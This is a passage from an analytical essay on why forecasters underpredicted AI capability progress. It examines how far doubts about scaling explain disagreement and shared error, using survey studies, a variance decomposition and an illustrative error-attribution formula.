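Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to general beliefs, and progress in many AI capabilities didn't seem to be a strong crux. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. A belief that the world changes slowly could plausibly cause both doubts about scaling and forecasts of slow progress. It can't fully explain both, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology.

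The two groups also trusted different people. Concerned participants said they would become much less worried if leading AI safety researchers did, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it would make no difference. The study suggested that people expect those whose judgement they trust to have good reasons for changing their minds, which would explain the answers better than loyalty.

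People on both sides had doubts about scaling. One sceptic thought AI would need richer theories of mind, including an idea of causality. A participant quoted in support of the concerned group's case also doubted that more computing power would be enough for superintelligence, but thought researchers could get there by cleverly combining existing methods. In the first section's terms, both had a low p, and the second had a high b.

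These results show that general beliefs can be hard to change, but they are only loosely relevant to capability forecasts because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly and the main question was about extinction. The groups were much closer on capabilities, and each gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. People in other fields don't change their minds easily either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

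People may also be bad at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would have little effect on their forecasts. But three of the six who became less worried during the project attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

In the larger 2022 tournament, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. If so, loyalty to their views should affect distant forecasts most. But honest reasoning from a theory could produce the same pattern, because even a firm believer in scaling expects few hard capabilities to arrive next year.

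### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could follow the same people for several years. LEAP already surveys its experts regularly, so it could ask them twice a year for p, a and b for about ten capabilities, along with their forecasts. It could also ask which AI systems they had used, how they felt about the companies that make them, and whose opinions they trusted. If people usually changed p first and their forecast dates afterwards, that would support the idea that theoretical beliefs drive forecasts.

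Knowing whether a researcher's theory or forecast changed first wouldn't be enough to prove that one caused the other. A new AI model might change both, the forecast immediately and the theory a year later. We need an experiment to show causation.

Field's survey included a small experiment that could serve as a model for testing whether beliefs cause forecasts. Each respondent rated nine statements before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Only about 28 people read each text, too few to detect a modest effect.

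A larger version could divide researchers at random into four groups:

- one reads an argument about whether existing methods are enough, with no new results in it;
- one sees recent test results that most people haven't heard about, with no argument;
- one learns which well-known researchers take each side;
- one reads something unrelated.

Everyone would give p, a, b and a set of forecasts before and after reading. Some forecasts should be about capabilities unrelated to the theory, as in the first section's ideal test. The experimenters could also pay a random half of each group for accurate forecasts, to see whether the link between doubt and later forecast dates weakened.

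If theory drives forecasts, we can use the formula from the first section to predict the size of the effect. If the argument lowers people's p by 0.10, and their a and b differ by 0.5, their forecasts should fall by 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If p falls and the forecasts stay where they are, theory isn't driving them. If the test results change people's p, watching progress affects theory. If names alone change both answers, people are probably following a camp, or at least deferring to people they trust. If doubters keep giving slower forecasts whatever they read, the cause may be something long-standing, such as training or temperament.

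An effect of 5 points would be hard to detect because forecasts vary so much from person to person. If forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 points, and people's answers before and after correlated at 0.7, the study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With four groups, that is about 800 people, more than twice the number of experts on LEAP but less than half the number who answered the HLMI question in 2023.

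## How much of the underprediction can doubts about scaling explain?

Doubts about scaling probably explain less than half of the underprediction, though nobody has collected the data for a proper estimate. They could explain most of it only if people who believed in scaling underpredicted by less than half as much as people who doubted it, or if the doubters' pessimism had spread to everyone else. The answer also depends on whether we are trying to explain why forecasters disagreed with one another or why most of them were wrong in the same direction.

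### Disagreement and shared error

Suppose an AI system passes some test in 2025. The half of forecasters who doubted scaling had all predicted 2035, and the half who believed in it had all predicted 2031. Doubt about scaling then explains all of the disagreement between forecasters, and its correlation with later dates is 1. But it explains only two of the eight years by which the average forecast was late, because the average would still have been six years late if everyone had believed in scaling.

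A belief can also explain the whole error without correlating with the forecasts. If every forecaster doubts scaling, and for that reason alone they all predict 2035, they don't differ in belief or forecast, so there is no correlation to find. A correlation shows only whether people who differ in their beliefs also differ in their forecasts, so adding ten years to everyone's forecast would not change it.

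People's forecasts also differ for many reasons unrelated to scaling. Suppose that in the first example the dates on each side also varied, with a standard deviation of ten years. The belief would then explain only about 4% of the variation in dates (a correlation of about 0.2), but it would still explain two of the eight years. So a survey could find a weak correlation even if the belief had a sizeable effect on the average forecast.

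### What the variation in forecasts can tell us

Murphy and colleagues measured how much LEAP's experts disagreed. On many questions, each expert gave a middle forecast and a range around it. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers and pooled the curves. Across all the questions that allowed this analysis, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variance, and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast accounted for the other 49%.

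For example, if one forecaster expects a test score of 40% and another expects 60%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance within forecasters is 10 squared, or 100. Each forecast is 10 points from the midpoint of 50%, so the variance between forecasters is also 100, and the total is split evenly between the two. The split would be the same whether the actual score was 50% or 90%, even though both forecasts would be much too low at 90%.

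LEAP's 51% therefore doesn't measure shared error. It also includes every reason experts disagree, so it doesn't estimate how much of the disagreement comes from doubts about scaling. If doubting scaling correlated at 0.3 with experts' middle forecasts, it would explain 9% of the disagreement, or less than 5% of all the variation.

Forecasters can disagree widely and still be mostly wrong in the same direction. In late 2025, LEAP asked forecasters about a hard programming test. Soon after the survey closed, a model matched the median expert's forecast for 2030, although the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the top quarter of superforecasters had forecast at least 60% for 2030.

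A more detailed analysis comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They wanted to know whether economists disagree about the economy's future because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or because they disagree about what better AI would do to the economy. Economists gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also forecast economic growth, both overall and in each scenario. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios and then split the variance in the growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

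| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% |

Disagreement makes up 16.4% of the total, and only about 2% of that disagreement is over how fast AI will improve. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who concluded in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI itself.

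The last share is tiny even though the economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress was. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. But their median growth forecast was 3.3% a year with rapid progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 2.0% with slow progress, so rapid progress adds an average of about one percentage point over the other two scenarios. Raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% therefore raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. The middle half of economists' forecasts for growth under rapid progress spanned 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

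As in the first section's formula, disagreement about whether scaling existing methods is enough affects forecasts only in proportion to how much the answer changes what people expect. Economists thought the answer would make little difference to expected economic growth, but it may make a large difference to the expected score on a mathematics test, so we can't apply the 0.3% to capability forecasts.

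Karger and colleagues may also have underestimated disagreement about AI. Two economists could both imagine rapid progress, but one might picture AI that barely qualifies as rapid progress and the other something far more capable. The analysis would count the difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the economists' written reasons suggest that they mostly understood the scenarios the same way.

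Researchers could apply the same method to scaling by replacing the scenarios with two possibilities, that existing methods are enough for a capability or that they are not. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from doubts about scaling, but it wouldn't explain any error that all the forecasters shared.

### Estimating the share of the error

To estimate how much of the shared error comes from doubts about scaling, we can compare the average error with what it would have been without them. Let s be the share of forecasters who doubt scaling. Let a be the number of years by which their forecasts are too late on average, and b the same number for everyone else. (Here a and b are errors in years, not the probabilities they stood for in the first section.) Then:

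average error = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If the doubters had forecast like everyone else, the average error would have been b. The part due to the belief is the difference:

s × a + (1 − s) × b − b = s × (a − b)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that doubters' forecasts are 10 years too late and other people's are 6 years too late. For s, we can use two figures from the 2022 survey of language researchers, in which 50% thought some important problems would need explicit linguistic structure and 83% rejected the strong claim for scaling.

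If s is 0.5, the average error is 8 years, and the belief accounts for 2 of them (0.5 × 4), or 25%. If s is 0.83, the average error is 9.32 years, and the belief accounts for 3.32 of them, or about 36%.

The result depends heavily on b. In this table, doubters' forecasts are always 10 years too late:

| Other people's error (b) | Share due to doubt if s = 0.5 | Share due to doubt if s = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
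| 0 years | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 67% | 77% |
| 4 years | 43% | 55% |
| 6 years | 25% | 36% |
| 8 years | 11% | 17% |
| 9 years | 5% | 8% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% |

Only the ratio between a and b matters, so errors of 5 and 3 years would give the same percentages as 10 and 6. The number of doubters matters less than we might expect, because when a is 10 and b is 6, the share due to doubt approaches only 40% as s approaches 1. For doubt to explain more than half the error, b must be less than half of a however many doubters there are, less than about 45% of a when s is 0.83, and less than a third of a when s is 0.5.

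The formula works poorly when errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. If doubters' forecasts are 4 years too late, believers' are 2 years too early and the groups are the same size, the average forecast is 1 year too late, but the formula attributes 3 years to doubt, or 300% of the average error. This problem could affect some recent forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts in AI Digest's survey for 2025 were about right on AI test scores, so there was little overall underprediction to explain.

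### Which numbers we know

We don't know a or b for any large group, because no study has sorted forecasts by belief about scaling and then scored them. Nobody can calculate how many years off the HLMI forecasts are until HLMI arrives.

We know more about s, but the survey's wording makes its value ambiguous. The claim that 83% of respondents rejected was so strong that many of them may still have expected scaling to work very well on any particular test, in which case s should be lower than 83%. Using 50% is also imperfect, because someone could think that one important problem needs linguistic structure and still expect fast progress on everything else, while others doubted scaling for different reasons.

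The percentages also leave out people who didn't take a side, who could be up to a fifth of respondents. If we count them all as not holding the belief, the 83% could fall to about 66% and the 50% to about 40%.

A bigger problem is that s should describe the people who made the forecasts. The survey covered language researchers, but most of the scored forecasts come from superforecasters, contest participants and mixed groups of experts. If only a fifth of the people forecasting a mathematics score doubted that scaling would raise it, doubt would explain about 12% of the error in the invented example.

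We may not need to know s. The part of the error due to the belief is the average error minus b, so if we know how far the whole group missed, we need only find out how far the believers missed.

Benjamin Todd expected scaling to continue, but he forecast a top score of 32% on the FrontierMath test for the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September, so his forecast was at least 62 points too low. The best score was 19% when Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about the test. A record score can't fall, so the lowest sensible forecast was 19%, which would have been 75 points too low. If everyone who expected scaling to continue had forecast 32%, as Todd did, and everyone else had expected no progress, doubts about scaling could explain at most 13 of the 75 points, or about 17%.

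One person can't represent all believers. If believers had predicted 70% on average, doubt could explain up to 68% of the error by the same calculation. But we have good reason to think that b was generally well above zero, since superforecasters and people worried about powerful AI also underpredicted progress, as shown earlier.

The formula also assumes that doubters would have forecast like everyone else if they had changed their minds about scaling. If they were also more cautious by temperament, or knew less about recent results, those differences caused some of the gap between a and b, and the formula overstates the effect of doubt.

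### If doubt spread to other people

The formula understates the effect of doubt if the doubters influenced other forecasters. In the earlier example, the two groups are the same size and their forecasts are 10 and 6 years too late. Suppose scepticism from experts added 2 years to the second group's forecasts. If nobody had doubted scaling, everyone's forecasts would have been 4 years too late instead of 8 on average. Doubt would then explain half of the error, twice as much as the formula gives.

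Superforecasters could have borrowed some doubt about scaling from experts, but no one has measured this effect. It was probably weaker among language researchers, who greatly overestimated their colleagues' support for scaling in the 2022 survey and so saw no clear sceptical majority to follow. If doubters adjusted their forecasts to fit what they thought their colleagues believed, they may have predicted faster progress as a result.

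However, Michael and colleagues found that predictions on this question varied widely around the average, so some respondents must have thought that most of their colleagues doubted scaling. People may also follow a few researchers they admire instead of the majority. The survey also doesn't show what generalist forecasters thought the experts believed. If those forecasters listened mainly to prominent critics of language models, they could have picked up a lot of doubt about scaling even while researchers overestimated support for it.

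### Other causes of the error

Three other causes could have made forecasts too slow. Doubters and believers could share all of them, but doubts about scaling could also make each one worse:

| Cause | Why believers might share it | How doubt could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Staying too close to the present level or an old trend | Most things change slowly, so this usually works | Doubters have a reason to expect a trend to stop |
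| Missing the growth in computing power | Someone can believe in scaling but underestimate spending | Doubters see less reason for companies to spend |
| Misjudging how hard a test is | Few people look closely at which problems models can solve | Doubters may think a test needs an ability that models lack |

The first cause is the habit of assuming that little will change, which is sensible but fails when something changes quickly. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People who had learned to trust such a rule would have underestimated the progress of language models, whatever they thought of scaling.

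But the same forecasters expected too much progress in carbon capture, so a general reluctance to predict change can't fully explain the underprediction. Perhaps they had specific doubts about AI, or AI test scores gave them less reason to expect a jump than carbon-capture companies' plans did.

Karger and colleagues also suggest that their respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. In LEAP's question about what share of US work hours would involve generative AI, respondents saw a starting figure of 2%. The researchers who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the low starting figure pulled respondents' forecasts down, it could have done so whether or not they doubted scaling.

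Forecasters may also notice recent growth but expect it to slow. In spring 2026, LEAP's median forecast for METR's benchmark implied that the length of software tasks AI could complete would double about every seven months until the end of the year. At that pace, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in autumn 2027, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected this in 2030. Superforecasters expected it in 2028. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. These could include doubts about scaling, but also worries about the cost of computing, which someone who believes in scaling might share.

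Participants in the 2022 tournament expected much less spending on training than occurred, which is some evidence that people missed the growth in computing power. Missing that growth explains less of the error in the late-2025 question about programming, because the median expert in the same survey expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030, in line with the International Energy Agency's projections. Even so, a model matched the experts' 2030 programming forecast almost immediately. But gigawatts measure electricity, so someone could foresee the data centres and still underestimate how much more computing newer chips would do with the same power.

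Misjudging the test seems a better explanation in that case. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that when the panel received the question, the four best models had each solved only one of the test's 15 problems, but together they had solved three, or 20%. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026, or about two problems. Even a forecaster who believed in scaling would have missed that existing models could already solve more of the test if they looked only at the best score of about 7%.

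Misjudging a test's difficulty can make forecasts too high as well as too low. AI Digest's respondents expected a higher score on a software-repair test in 2025 than any model achieved. Misjudgment would explain consistent underprediction only if people overestimated the difficulty of tests more often than they underestimated it. Doubts about what neural networks can do could produce that bias, but so could judging a test by how hard it is for people.

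Because these causes overlap, we can't add up their shares of the error. Suppose doubters predicted too little spending on computing because they thought larger models wouldn't work, and this made the average forecast two years too late. Removing the doubt would correct the error, but so would telling the forecasters how much companies were about to spend, so the same two years can be attributed to either cause. An estimate that doubt explains 25% of the error therefore doesn't mean that the other causes explain exactly 75%.
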